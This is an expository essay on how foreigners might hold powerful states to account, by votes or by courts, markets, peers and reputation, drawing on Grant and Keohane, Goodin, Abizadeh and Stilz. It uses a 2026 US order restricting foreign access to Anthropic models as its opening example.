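# How outsiders can hold powerful states to account, by vote or by other means

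## What it means for a state to answer to outsiders

Governments make decisions that affect people outside their borders, who cannot vote them out. Political theorists and international relations scholars treat this as a problem of accountability. They ask who may demand that a powerful state justify its decisions, and what happens to the state if its justification is poor.

In a recent example from AI, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, issued on 12 June 2026, applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic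 understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the company considered a minor flaw. To comply, it switched both models off for all customers. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access, and the EU raised the matter with the White House, as The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Eighteen days later the US Commerce Department lifted the order in a settlement with Anthropic, which is also American. Sobhan (2026) gives the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company falls short.

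The foreigners who lost access were outsiders: people affected by a state's actions who are not its citizens and cannot vote in it. One way to hold a powerful state to account is to give outsiders a vote. Another keeps the franchise as it is and relies on courts, other governments, public opinion, funders and markets, or on third parties acting for people too weak to act for themselves. Sceptics reply that neither approach does much unless somebody can punish the state. If they are right, a state that pulled far enough ahead in AI might answer to nobody abroad.

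### What counts as accountability

People often use "accountability" loosely, for any occasion on which a powerful actor suffers for what it did. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define it more narrowly. One actor is accountable to another when the second has the right to hold the first to certain standards, judge whether it has met them, and impose a sanction if it has not. The person or body with that right is the accountability holder. A sanction is any penalty for failing to meet the standards, from a damaged reputation to a prison sentence. The holder also needs information about the actor's conduct in order to judge it.

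Accountability requires more than information and sanctions. People must also generally recognise that the standards are legitimate, that one party has the authority to wield power, and that the other has the authority to hold it to account. The standards need not be laws. Grant and Keohane treat the activist campaign against Nike in the late 1990s, over sweatshop labour among its contractors, as a case of critics holding a firm to a standard of conduct, even though Nike had not necessarily broken any law.

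The right to demand an answer can exist only on paper. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, gives the example of Stalin, who was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. A member who demanded an account from him would soon have been killed. Accountability is therefore a power relationship as well as a moral one, and it comes in degrees. Those entitled to an answer may not know what to ask, the power-wielder may conceal things, and the sanction may change nothing. Punishing someone is also often a burden on the punisher, who will therefore do it less.

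Keohane's 2003 definition of accountability was looser than the one he and Grant settled on two years later. Under the earlier definition, an accountability relationship exists wherever someone claims a right to influence a power-wielder who has discretion, and actually has that influence. Keohane himself noted that this makes almost every collective body accountable to some extent. The definition is too loose for judging superpowers, because any complaint that had some effect would show that the state was accountable. The 2005 definition is more useful here because a powerful state can fail to meet it.

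The Anthropic case shows why both judgement and sanction matter. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the order by urging countries to diversify their supply of AI, but said that "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He was warning about dependence and did not accuse Washington of a breach. The London institute Chatham House did pass judgement. Its comment *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the administration's approach as volatile and damaging to global safety and governance. But an institute can impose no sanction beyond any harm its opinion does to a government's reputation.

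Unlike some other restraints, accountability always works after the fact, when someone exposes an action, judges it and punishes it. But the expectation of a penalty may also keep an official from acting in the first place.

### Restraints that are not accountability

Grant and Keohane distinguish coercion from accountability. In the classical European balance of power, a state whose treaty partner broke the treaty had no authority to appeal to and had to rely on its own strength. Fear of war restrained governments, sometimes effectively, but Grant and Keohane deny that it held them accountable in a meaningful sense. They say the same of unilateral force today, even though the people using it often talk of holding an enemy to account.

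Checks and balances stop an action from going ahead until bodies with different institutional interests agree to it. The US president's veto is a check because it comes before a bill becomes law, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it comes after the conduct that Congress wants to punish. World politics has very few checks, and no foreign body had to consent before the order of 12 June took effect.

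A negotiation constraint limits a state because it needs the cooperation of others, without anyone enforcing a standard. Nineteenth-century governments that bargained over tariffs could not get everything they wanted, but they had made no prior commitments through multilateral institutions to which others could hold them. Much of the foreign reaction in June 2026 involved this kind of constraint. According to the German broadcaster DW, in *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that his country would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight, which was a customer's threat to buy elsewhere. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, came nearer to stating a standard when he called at the G7 summit for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, though one leader's proposal is still far from being an accepted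 standard.

In practice, bargaining and pressure from standards overlap. Grant and Keohane describe the dispute over farm subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade. The subsidies seriously harmed very poor countries, and rich countries were spending about seven times as much on them as on development aid. An emerging standard put pressure on rich countries' governments, which found the subsidies hard to defend, partly because they had spent years criticising one another's agricultural protectionism. At the same time, developing countries were bargaining by refusing to sign trade agreements without concessions. Both pressures helped move the WTO, haltingly, towards restricting the subsidies.

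The difference still matters to outsiders because bargaining helps only those who have something the state wants. A government with a large market can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a poor country with little to sell or spend can make no such threat, however badly the decision hurts it. An accepted standard could in principle protect both. But Grant and Keohane conclude that negotiation constraints do more than accountability mechanisms to restrain relatively powerful states, and that even these constraints weaken on any single issue as the state grows stronger.

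### Who is entitled to demand an answer

People who agree that a powerful body should be accountable may still disagree about who should hold it to account. Grant and Keohane trace much of the confusion about accountability to two rival answers to this question.

On the participation model, power-wielders answer to the people their actions affect. The reasoning is that nobody else can both know and care about your interests as well as you do, so ideally you would decide for yourself. When a decision has to be collective, each person should have an equal say, because people deserve equal treatment. Power is legitimate to the extent that its results reflect what the people affected want.

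In the delegation model, power-wielders answer to those who entrusted them with power. Authority differs from brute strength because somebody consented to hand it over for a purpose, and it remains legitimate only while it serves that purpose. Officials breach this trust when they exceed the powers of their office or use them for other ends. Grant and Keohane also see a practical advantage in delegation, because people who give specific powers to a specific official know whom to blame and can judge the official's decisions without having taken part in them.

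Each model has two versions, depending on how much freedom the power-wielder has.

| The power-wielder is | Participation: answers to those affected | Delegation: answers to those who gave it power |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument | Direct democracy: officials do what the people told them to do | Principal–agent: officials faithfully carry out the wishes of whoever empowered them |
| An authority with discretion | Populist: leaders choose the policies, and people who approve of the results give them further powers | Trustee: officials use their own judgement to perform the duties of their office |

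Frequent elections, referendums and term limits suit direct democracy. A populist leader claims to speak for the whole people against special interests, and elections become verdicts on that leader's record. The principal–agent version borrows from the economics of employment, in which a good employee does what the employer would have done. It does not fit judges, who are trustees, because part of their duty is to refuse the wishes of those who appointed them when the law requires it. In the lower row of the table, nobody directs particular decisions in advance, and restraint depends on checks or on being held to account afterwards.

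Under the two models, the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, should answer to very different people. Governments created the Bank and fund it, and its voting rules give the major financial powers control of its executive board. By Grant and Keohane's account, senior officials who seriously antagonise the US government have to resign, as Joseph Stiglitz did when he was the Bank's chief economist. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work. Yet the Bank itself has called for the "empowerment" of poor people, so that public institutions would answer to them, and one can easily apply that argument to the Bank. A farmer who loses land to a dam that the Bank financed has a large stake in its decisions but no seat on its board. The Bank would be a different institution if it answered to this farmer instead of the US Treasury Secretary.

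This also explains why the two sides in such disputes don't address each other's complaints, both of which can be correct. Bank officials answer to supervisors and ultimately to governments, and they ask whom the campaigning groups answer to. The campaigners reply that the Bank ignores the people it affects.

Inside a democracy the two models mostly don't conflict, because citizens both give the government its power and live under its decisions, so an election satisfies either model. They do conflict for outsiders, because no body representing the world's population ever authorised the United States, or any other state, to act. Foreigners therefore usually cannot complain that a state misused power they entrusted to it. Unless the state has bound itself by treaty, their claim has to rest on how its actions affect them.

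### External accountability with and without a vote

Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, similarly distinguishes internal from external accountability. Internal accountability is to those who created an organisation or who supply its money and legitimacy. For example, a chief executive answers to a board, and the board to shareholders. External accountability is to people outside the organisation whom its actions affect. The World Bank is internally accountable to its rich shareholders, and Keohane thinks we might want it to be externally accountable to poor farmers too.

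A state can be highly accountable to its own people and barely accountable to outsiders. The US government answers to voters, Congress and domestic courts, and none of them has to give a foreigner's interests the same weight as a citizen's. Grant and Keohane point out that democracy at home can even make matters worse for outsiders, when voters favor a policy that harms people abroad. Powerful democracies are accountable, so the dispute is over who gets to hold them to account, and Keohane regards external accountability as the kind that matters most morally.

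Whether a state should answer to affected foreigners is a separate question from whether they need a vote to make it answer. People often confuse the two. An advocate may assume that foreigners deserve a vote because they deserve an answer, while a critic may conclude that states owe foreigners no answer because a worldwide electorate is impossible. Keohane agrees with the critic that global electoral democracy is illusory under any conditions he could foresee, but he rejects the critic's conclusion because non-electoral mechanisms of external accountability already exist, though he admits that they are often weak. Besides voting, the means of external accountability include courts, criticism from other governments, and pressure from investors or customers.

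Grant and Keohane find seven accountability mechanisms at work in world politics, none of them a vote, and class three (market, peer and reputational pressure) as involving "forms of participation". This is participation in a loose sense, because the participants are bondholders, consumers, other governments and newspaper readers, who are frequently not the people the decision hurt. Keohane concedes that the rich control financial markets almost by definition, and that campaigning groups over-represent liberal professionals in rich countries. Someone who holds the participation model and wants each affected person to have an equal say could accept all three mechanisms as useful and still think that none of them meets that demand.

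### Decisive AI superiority

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. For decisive AI superiority, a state needs only a lead in AI so large that no rival or coalition can seriously harm it, whether or not it tries to rule anyone.

The United States was not in that position in June 2026. It had about 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 15% for China and less than 5% for Europe, according to figures from the German economist Clemens Fuest that DW reported. Despite this lead, Macron could still threaten to take France's business elsewhere.

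Keohane judged in 2006 that extremely powerful states were already "virtually immune" from accountability when they refused to accept it. Much of what still restrained them was their need for other countries' cooperation and good opinion. A state with decisive AI superiority might need far less of either, so every mechanism that depends on the state having something to lose could fail when outsiders had most to fear from it.

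## The case for giving affected foreigners a vote

The most ambitious way to make a powerful state answer to outsiders is to let them vote. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea behind this to the Roman law code of Justinian, under which what touches all similarly must be approved by all. In 1970 the American political theorist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form, which theorists call the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But he also repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that people in his country should take part in US elections because the results had such consequences for them. Dahl saw some wisdom in the remark but also a sign of trouble. Some later theorists have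 argued that foreigners should have such a vote.

### Two arguments for a wider franchise

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the best-known argument, which he first made in 2007. He thinks democrats need a principle for deciding who belongs to the electorate, and rejects the view of some theorists who take the existing community as given and ask only how it should govern itself. Otherwise, he argues, the campaigns to enfranchise workers, women, African Americans and Aboriginal Australians would have had nothing to do with democracy, and a country where one person in a thousand can vote would be as democratic as any other. He proposes that a decision should belong to the people whose interests it affects. Because people are usually the best judges of their own interests, protecting those interests generally means giving people a vote.

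Who counts as "affected" can depend on the result of the vote. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river that flows into its neighbour. If the dam goes ahead, farmers downstream lose their water. If voters reject it, the farmers lose nothing and, on a narrow reading, had no claim to take part. But the result may depend on whether the farmers can vote, so nobody can draw up the electoral roll by waiting to see whom the decision affects. Goodin therefore counts everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. He adds the factual premise that just about everyone in the world has something at stake in some possible outcome of nearly every decision. It follows that everyone should be able to vote on everything, in one global democracy.

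Goodin sees no harm in including a few people who have nothing at stake. He argues that if people vote only on their interests, those with no interests at stake will vote at random and make no difference to the result. This is doubtful, because voters without a stake may vote from prejudice, out of loyalty to an ally or in return for a bribe. Goodin himself accepts that non-random votes would be a concern.

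He asks for less in a chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, the first part of Fung and Gray's (2024) edited book on affected interests. He argues that territory used to be a good guide to who should vote together, because neighbours dealt with one another more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more matters than with distant strangers. In a country as closed as Japan before the American navy arrived in the 1850s, a national electorate would have included almost everyone with a stake. But states now routinely affect lives abroad, for instance by waging war or dumping farm surpluses. Goodin would still leave local matters to local voters, but he would add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, for matters that cross borders. Everyone those matters affect would have one vote for its representatives. People's stakes differ from issue to issue, but he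 expects them to even out if the body handles enough different issues.

Foreigners may also have a claim that does not rest on their interests. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that coercion always intrudes on a person's autonomy, even if plenty of good options remain, because it subjects that person to the will of another. A state that regards people as free and equal must therefore justify its coercion to them. On Abizadeh's account, liberalism requires only that a good justification exists, but democracy also requires that the people a state coerces have an actual opportunity to help decide how it uses its power. Otherwise the edicts of an enlightened autocrat could count as democratic. Border controls, with their dogs, fences, detention and deportation, coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh concludes that a democratic state owes foreigners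 a part in deciding how its borders work.

Abizadeh's argument is about who should control the border, and it leaves open how easy the border should be to cross. In his view, citizens and foreigners might jointly agree to let each state set its own entry policy, but a state may not give itself that right. Because there is no global institution through which foreigners could grant it, he concludes that present border regimes lack democratic legitimacy.

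The two arguments would give the vote to different people. American farm subsidies can ruin a cotton grower in West Africa, but they don't coerce him, so he has a claim based only on his interests. The same is true of most foreigners who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the order bound the company and not its customers. A migrant whom guards stop at the border has a claim on both grounds. A foreigner may also have both if a state threatens to prosecute him for counterfeiting or terrorism committed abroad. Goodin notes that many states now write such laws to apply worldwide. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the coercion principle has serious difficulties of its own and might work best as one part of the all-affected principle.

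Coercion may also give fewer foreigners a claim to a vote than Abizadeh supposes. According to *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of his argument, state coercion needs democratic backing only from people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. By that test, a tourist turned away once at an airport would probably have no claim, while a long-settled foreign resident might.

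### Proposals for institutions

Neither argument settles how billions of people would vote. The British political theorist David Held offered the best-known design in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). Under his "cosmopolitan democracy", people would be citizens of several political communities at once, from their city up to the world, and would take part in each. He proposed regional parliaments, cross-border referendums among people with a stake in a particular issue, and eventually a global parliament. States would survive, but a common body of democratic law would limit them. Held recognized that enforcing this law would require force, and he wanted states to transfer a growing share of their coercive power to regional and global institutions.

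The international lawyers Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed a simpler plan in 2000 and 2001, for a global assembly elected directly by the world's people. Citizens' groups or a few willing governments could set it up without first getting the great powers to agree, and it would gain authority as more people voted and more states joined. The European Parliament is an encouraging precedent. It began in the 1950s as a mainly consultative body of national parliamentarians, held its first direct elections in 1979, and now makes law jointly with the member governments. But those governments gave it its powers by treaty, and none of them was a superpower.

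### What a vote would add

Outsiders without a vote usually need somebody else to take up their case. The Chagos islanders, whom Britain removed from their homes in the Indian Ocean, needed Mauritius to get theirs before international courts. A vote would give outsiders standing that doesn't depend on a patron, which can lose interest or trade the claim away for something it wants more.

Voters can also influence a decision before it is made, whereas courts and critics usually respond after the harm. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Foreign governments have no democratic way to influence the project, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. If their people had been able to vote on the project,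 they could have opposed it before the first launch, even in a poor country with no soldiers to send. Outsiders who are badly hurt often lack money and an army, but they would need neither to punish officials by voting them out.

Consulting foreigners is no substitute for giving them a vote. The political theorist Anna Stilz, who criticises the all-affected principle in Fung and Gray's collection, observes that a benevolent monarch's subjects would have no power over his decisions even if he considered their interests, gave them advocates and heard their pleas. But she doubts that a vote would give a foreigner much power either. One ballot among more than seven billion gives negligible control, and people on the losing side must live under decisions they rejected. That is true, but it is nearly as true of a voter in India or the United States. Large groups of voters have influence because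 politicians need their support, and at present politicians don't need the support of foreigners.

### Whether there is a global public

Grant and Keohane call proposals like Falk and Strauss's "premature at best", though they are more sympathetic to Held's vision as a distant goal. In their view, the world has no public that could hold anyone to account. No legal institution defines a body of people with authority to act globally. There is also no public in the sociological sense, because only a very small minority of people identify and communicate with others globally, or even follow world events closely. In surveys of 70 countries during the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world, while 38% identified primarily with their nation and 47% with their locality or region.

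The legal half of this objection is weak, because the proposals would create a legally defined electorate. Abizadeh replies more fundamentally that no people could have chosen its own membership by a democratic vote, since somebody would first have had to decide who could vote on that, and so on without end. If democracy required a people whose boundaries were already legitimate, no existing democracy would qualify. He concludes that the electorate has no fixed limit in principle.

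The sociological half is harder to answer. Melissa Williams, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, argues that a people can form across borders when its members depend on one another, recognise this and set out to make binding decisions together. She points to the climate movement, to the Indigenous peoples whose organising produced a United Nations declaration on their rights, and to La Vía Campesina, a peasants' movement that organises democratically from the local level to the global. But these groups consist of people who chose to join a cause. Grant and Keohane had already accepted that partial publics like these exist, but denied that they represent the world's population.

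Williams thinks people can unite first and build institutions afterwards, whereas Stilz thinks a people forms only when its members cooperate through shared political institutions and come to value doing so. On her view, a global public might form after a world assembly began work, but she stresses that the process can fail and leave whole groups alienated. She also doubts that voters in the Netherlands and the Central African Republic know much about each other's interests, and she expects both to put their compatriots first. So a global electorate is possible, but one created today would probably vote badly on many questions. Voters would have an easier task in smaller electorates formed for particular problems. In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, a chapter in the same book, Terry Macdonald supports this kind of variety, arguing that who takes part, and how,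 should differ from one institution to another according to what actually gives people the power to advance their interests.

### Where affectedness stops

Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough to give people a right to take part, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting governments. Anyone affected by world interest rates could join those of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Goodin accepts conclusions like these in his 2007 argument.

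Other defenders count fewer effects. Rubenstein, in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, counts only significant effects on people's basic interests, and gives more influence to people whose basic interests are more affected. Otherwise, she notes, wealthy American corporations could claim a say in Mexican environmental policy because it slightly reduced their profits. Mark Warren, writing in Fung and Gray's book, similarly counts effects on people's chances to develop their abilities and govern their own lives. Effects on food, shelter and security matter on this test, but missing a new film does not. Most petrol buyers would have no claim against OPEC, though a family that went hungry because of fuel prices might.

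Stilz replies that people often have no right to vote on a decision even when it seriously affects them. In an example she takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice among four suitors will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its current students and faculty combined, so if everyone affected could vote on admissions, the rejected applicants could probably vote themselves in. When the Navajo Nation decides which language to use in its schools, English teachers elsewhere may lose work, but Stilz thinks the decision belongs to the Navajo alone. If defenders exempt all these choices, they are relying mainly on a theory of rights, and very little on who is affected, to decide who gets a vote. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related objection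 that arguments for global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected.

These examples show that being affected by a state's decisions is not enough alone to determine who should vote. They do not defeat the claims of people whom a foreign state seriously harms, because Stilz herself denies that a self-governing people may significantly harm others. She would protect those people through international courts or regulators. Warren defends the principle but relies on protest, public argument, advocacy groups and the right to sue for most cross-border problems. Restricting the principle to serious harm therefore makes it more plausible but weakens the case for a vote in particular.

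### Who would outvote whom

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if everyone could vote in US elections, Americans would be a small minority of voters. Goodin's higher tier partly addresses this problem because foreigners would have no vote on American schools or policing. But trade, war and immigration cross borders, and citizens care a great deal about controlling them. Abizadeh requires that people take part as free equals, which rules out simple majority voting where a permanent majority can impose its will on a permanent minority without giving reasons. Supermajority rules are a familiar protection, but any rule that lets Americans block a foreign majority also lets them block what foreigners most need from them.

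Outsiders who are given a vote can still be outvoted. Stilz imagines Peruvian factories whose pollution blows into Bolivia. If the two countries voted on the matter as one electorate, about 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians to protect their own jobs, and the pollution would continue with a democratic mandate. An international regulator that heard the Bolivians but gave them no vote might treat them better. Stilz also asks what we would think if the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany in 1945 after a joint referendum in which Americans outvoted Germans, leaving the Germans with equal votes but no control over their future.

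These cases show that equal votes may not protect a minority, although Stilz accepts that a better-designed democratic procedure might do more for the Bolivians than a simple majority vote. The design of the procedure would matter more to a small population harmed by a large one than simply having a vote.

### If powerful states refuse

No powerful state is likely to let foreigners vote on its policies. Goodin concedes that a worldwide franchise may be politically impossible, and that it might even be wrong to pursue one while people's sympathies are as limited as they are.

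But a state may owe foreigners a vote even if it refuses to grant one. Goodin's chapter for Fung and Gray describes the period before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to much of the middle class. The radical newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* expected that people who had won their own freedom would help others to win theirs, but many middle-class people preferred to keep things as they were once they could vote. Working men then had little hope of getting the vote soon, but their claim to it was as good as before, and many gained it in 1867 and 1884. The comparison shows only that a claim can outlast a refusal. British workers could strike and riot in the country whose government they wanted to influence, and most outsiders have nothing like that leverage over a superpower.

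Whether infeasibility counts against the claim to a vote depends on its cause. If people could never learn enough about one another to vote responsibly in a global election, that would count against the claim, since nobody can owe what is impossible. A government's unwillingness doesn't count against it in the same way, because the government could do what it refuses to do. Its refusal is still a good reason to work on other remedies, since a plan that nobody can carry out protects no one in the meantime. The claim can guide that work if it is used as an early warning, which Fung and Gray describe as a modest use of the all-affected principle. When a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it, somebody should investigate, even if the right remedy turns out not to be a vote.

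Goodin observes that a binding law needs force behind it, partly physical and partly moral. If a powerful state agreed to let foreigners vote in its own elections, they would help choose the people who command its army and run its administration. To ignore the result, a government would have to defy its own constitution, and citizens who had voted for the winning side would have their own reasons to resist. Foreigners' votes would then bind the state about as firmly as citizens' votes do, until it changed the law to take those votes away. Powerful states also have more reason to refuse this arrangement than any other.

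A separate world assembly could start without a superpower's consent, but the superpower could ignore it. The assembly would have moral authority if enough people voted for it, but it would depend on states for police and money. The European Union shows that voters in many countries can help make law that governments obey, but it relies on national courts and officials to enforce that law, and member states can leave, as Britain did. Outsiders can rely on a vote instead of their own wealth or soldiers only if someone else is able and willing to enforce the result.

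## The case for accountability without votes

Foreigners are unlikely to get a vote in a powerful state soon, and the people it harms in the meantime need some other remedy. Grant and Keohane want to build one from existing tools, none of which requires a world electorate. They would ask how to limit particular abuses by particular power-wielders rather than try to design an ideal global system.

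Keohane thinks that holding out for world democracy is dangerous. People who believe that only elections make power accountable, and who see no world elections coming, are left with two bad options. They can accept rule by international officials and experts whom ordinary people cannot remove, or they can return power to national governments because they think democracy works only there. Keohane accepts that international bodies can become corrupt or oppressive and need restraint. But he says that trusting states to manage a connected world without such bodies is like letting a four-year-old play with real guns. He proposes a "pluralistic accountability system", in which many groups with different interests each have some hold over the powerful. Such a system would be untidy, but Keohane had already argued in 2003 that the realistic alternative is very little accountability.

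### Seven ways to demand an answer

Keohane's 2003 list had eight mechanisms, including elections, all drawn from the ways democracies hold officials to account. He and Grant later dropped elections as irrelevant to global institutions, leaving seven mechanisms that each depend on a different kind of information.

| Mechanism | Who demands the answer | Who has to answer | Sanction | Information it needs |
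|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Their subordinates | Lost pay, duties or career prospects | Reviews of performance |
| Supervisory | States | International organisations and their heads | Tighter limits on what they may do, loss of office | Reports, and complaints from constituents |
| Fiscal | Funders | The bodies they fund | Budget cuts | Reports from the funded body |
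| Legal | Courts | Officials or agencies | Anything from reduced authority to prison | Lawsuits and evidence of a breach |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Firms and governments | Costlier capital or none, lost sales | Financial results and known practices |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Loss of cooperation and support | Experience of dealing with them |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Individuals or agencies | Lost prestige and self-esteem | Widely available facts about conduct |

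Several of these mechanisms have been used within or against the United Nations. Its Secretary-General has hierarchical authority over the staff, though Keohane reports that the UN punished no official after its force in Bosnia failed to protect the "safe areas" there. The Secretary-General answers to the Security Council, the UN body that can authorise force, and Boutros Boutros-Ghali lost his chance of a second term because the United States opposed him. Funders have also put pressure on the UN by withholding money. The Soviet Union refused to pay for UN operations in the Congo in the early 1960s, and the United States began a long struggle over its own unpaid dues in the mid-1980s. In these supervisory and fiscal cases, a superpower demanded accountability without having to answer to anyone itself.

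Legal accountability is narrower because a court judges only whether an official obeyed the law, not whether the policy was wise or kind. Grant and Keohane give the example of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. They point out that it has no participatory element, so a mechanism can hold people to account without involving the public.

Market accountability is accountability to investors and consumers, who usually punish by taking their money elsewhere. In world financial crises, for example, investors have refused to lend to the governments of developing countries. Oil tankers owned by well-known companies are safer on average than those with anonymous owners, and Keohane thinks this is because the well-known companies worry about boycotts. Market pressure fits the definition of accountability less well than the other mechanisms.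 An investor who sells a government's bonds for fear of default imposes a cost on it, but doesn't enforce a standard of conduct or ask for an explanation. Much of what Grant and Keohane put under this heading might be better described as a negotiation constraint. A consumer boycott over sweatshops is a clearer case of accountability, because the boycotters apply a standard.

Peers can hold even critics of the powerful to account. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from dumping its Brent Spar oil installation at sea, alleging that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that its figure was far too high. An independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's original estimate. Campaigning groups have few resources besides the trust of other groups, journalists and donors,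 and they lose that trust if they raise too many false alarms.

Reputation matters in all these mechanisms, but it can also work alone. The justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life, and Congress cannot cut their salaries. They still have to justify their decisions in written opinions, which other judges and scholars criticize in detail. Keohane believes that a devastating critique is a real sanction for a justice. That may be true of people whose careers depend on the quality of their reasoning, but a government with an election to win may care much less about what foreign experts think.

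Reputational accountability also fails when the public does not know what happened. Keohane gives the example of the Security Council, which rejected a Belgian request to strengthen a UN mission before the mass killings in Rwanda in 1994. It did so without publicity, so outsiders could not criticise the refusal. He thought more openness was the most important improvement the Council could make, since no court reviewed its decisions and no voters could remove its members.

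### Weak states, middling states and great powers

Grant and Keohane find that these mechanisms affect different kinds of state very unevenly. Poor countries that need foreign aid to balance their budgets face fiscal and supervisory accountability, often through the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. The UN may also supervise a state that has broken down, as in parts of the former Yugoslavia. Governments usually accept such oversight only when they are in great difficulty. Even weak governments often evade the conditions of their loans, but because they need the money, lenders can still hold them to account to a substantial degree.

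How far outsiders can restrain a state that pays its own way but is not a great power depends largely on how it governs itself and how closely it deals with other countries. Outsiders could do little to North Korea and Myanmar, which needed little from the rest of the world. Saddam Hussein's Iraq raised money illegally and held out for years against the Security Council's demands over its weapons programmes. A democracy with many ties abroad is easier to restrain, chiefly because it needs other countries' cooperation on many matters. Members of the European Union, for instance, try to act in line with one another.

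Great powers are the hardest states to hold to account, and Grant and Keohane mainly have the United States in mind. They argue that large, powerful states do not depend on markets or on money from other governments, so nobody can threaten to cut off their funding. No strong body of international law governs them, and they often resist the courts that exist. Grant and Keohane find that criticism from other governments and damage to reputation are the only forms of external accountability that consistently apply to these states across a range of issues.

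Their claim about markets is the most doubtful of these. The US government borrows heavily from abroad, and a year later Keohane himself wrote that investors may restrain democratic governments by making further debt expensive. He meant governments that please today's voters at the expense of future taxpayers. But lenders who discourage a government from borrowing too much are protecting their money and perhaps the government's own citizens, and they may not object to what it does to foreigners. So even if the claim is wrong about debt, it could still be right about accountability to outsiders.

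The two mechanisms that remain did not stop the invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny the war legitimacy, and the United States went ahead. Grant and Keohane give several reasons why it was largely immune to this pressure. Governments did not firmly agree on what would have made the war legitimate, so critics had no settled standard to appeal to. The United States also had ample resources, including force. Its government had strong support at home, and foreign criticism did not turn the public against it. A superpower would still have its resources in a dispute where governments agreed that it was in the wrong.

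The major exception is the WTO, which can issue rulings that bind even its most powerful members and may require them to change their domestic laws. Keohane's broader theory of international cooperation helps explain why powerful states agreed to this. States set up shared rules out of self-interest, because rules make agreements easier to reach and promises more credible. A government that wants others to keep their markets open gains from a system that also binds it.

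The WTO has no police, so its members impose the sanctions themselves. Grant and Keohane observe that this can work among states of roughly equal power. This suggests that even the best example of legal accountability for great powers needs several states strong enough to hurt one another. The system has also proved fragile, since the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019 after the United States blocked new judges.

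Grant and Keohane conclude that the WTO and the World Bank, whose meetings drew protesters, are among the most accountable bodies in world politics, because governments supervise them closely and control their budgets. The powerful governments behind them are far less accountable to outsiders. Keohane adds that campaigners who lose an argument to those governments often blame the organisation instead. This weakens public support for international institutions and helps politicians, particularly on the American right, who would like to ignore foreign opinion.

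### Standards without a global public

In a democracy, the public more or less settles what counts as an abuse of power. There is no such public for the whole world, so the standards have to come from elsewhere. Grant and Keohane find three informal sources. Human rights norms are the most developed. Many people also now accept that some democratic principles apply everywhere, such as the right to a voice in how one's own country is run. The third source is growing moral pressure against extreme inequality between rich and poor countries.

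International law adds firmer standards. They come from treaties, long-standing customs that states regard as binding, and a few rules, such as the ban on piracy, that apply with or without a treaty. Critics can also cite an international organisation's charter and declared aims against it. The World Bank's founding articles in the 1940s dealt mainly with postwar reconstruction, investment and trade, but by 2003 its website described reducing poverty as the overarching goal of its work. Campaigners could then judge the Bank by its effect on the poor without first having to persuade it to make poverty a priority.

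Human rights and law can conflict. An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 war against Serbia legitimate because its purpose was to protect an innocent population, even though it broke the UN Charter. In this case, the human rights standard helped to excuse powerful states that had broken the law. Grant and Keohane describe the relevant human rights norms as those widely shared by elites and publics in the most powerful states. Outsiders can appeal to these norms, and a government that has publicly endorsed them will find them awkward to dismiss. But these norms are least likely to help with an injury that people in powerful countries do not yet see as wrong.

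### A test for international institutions

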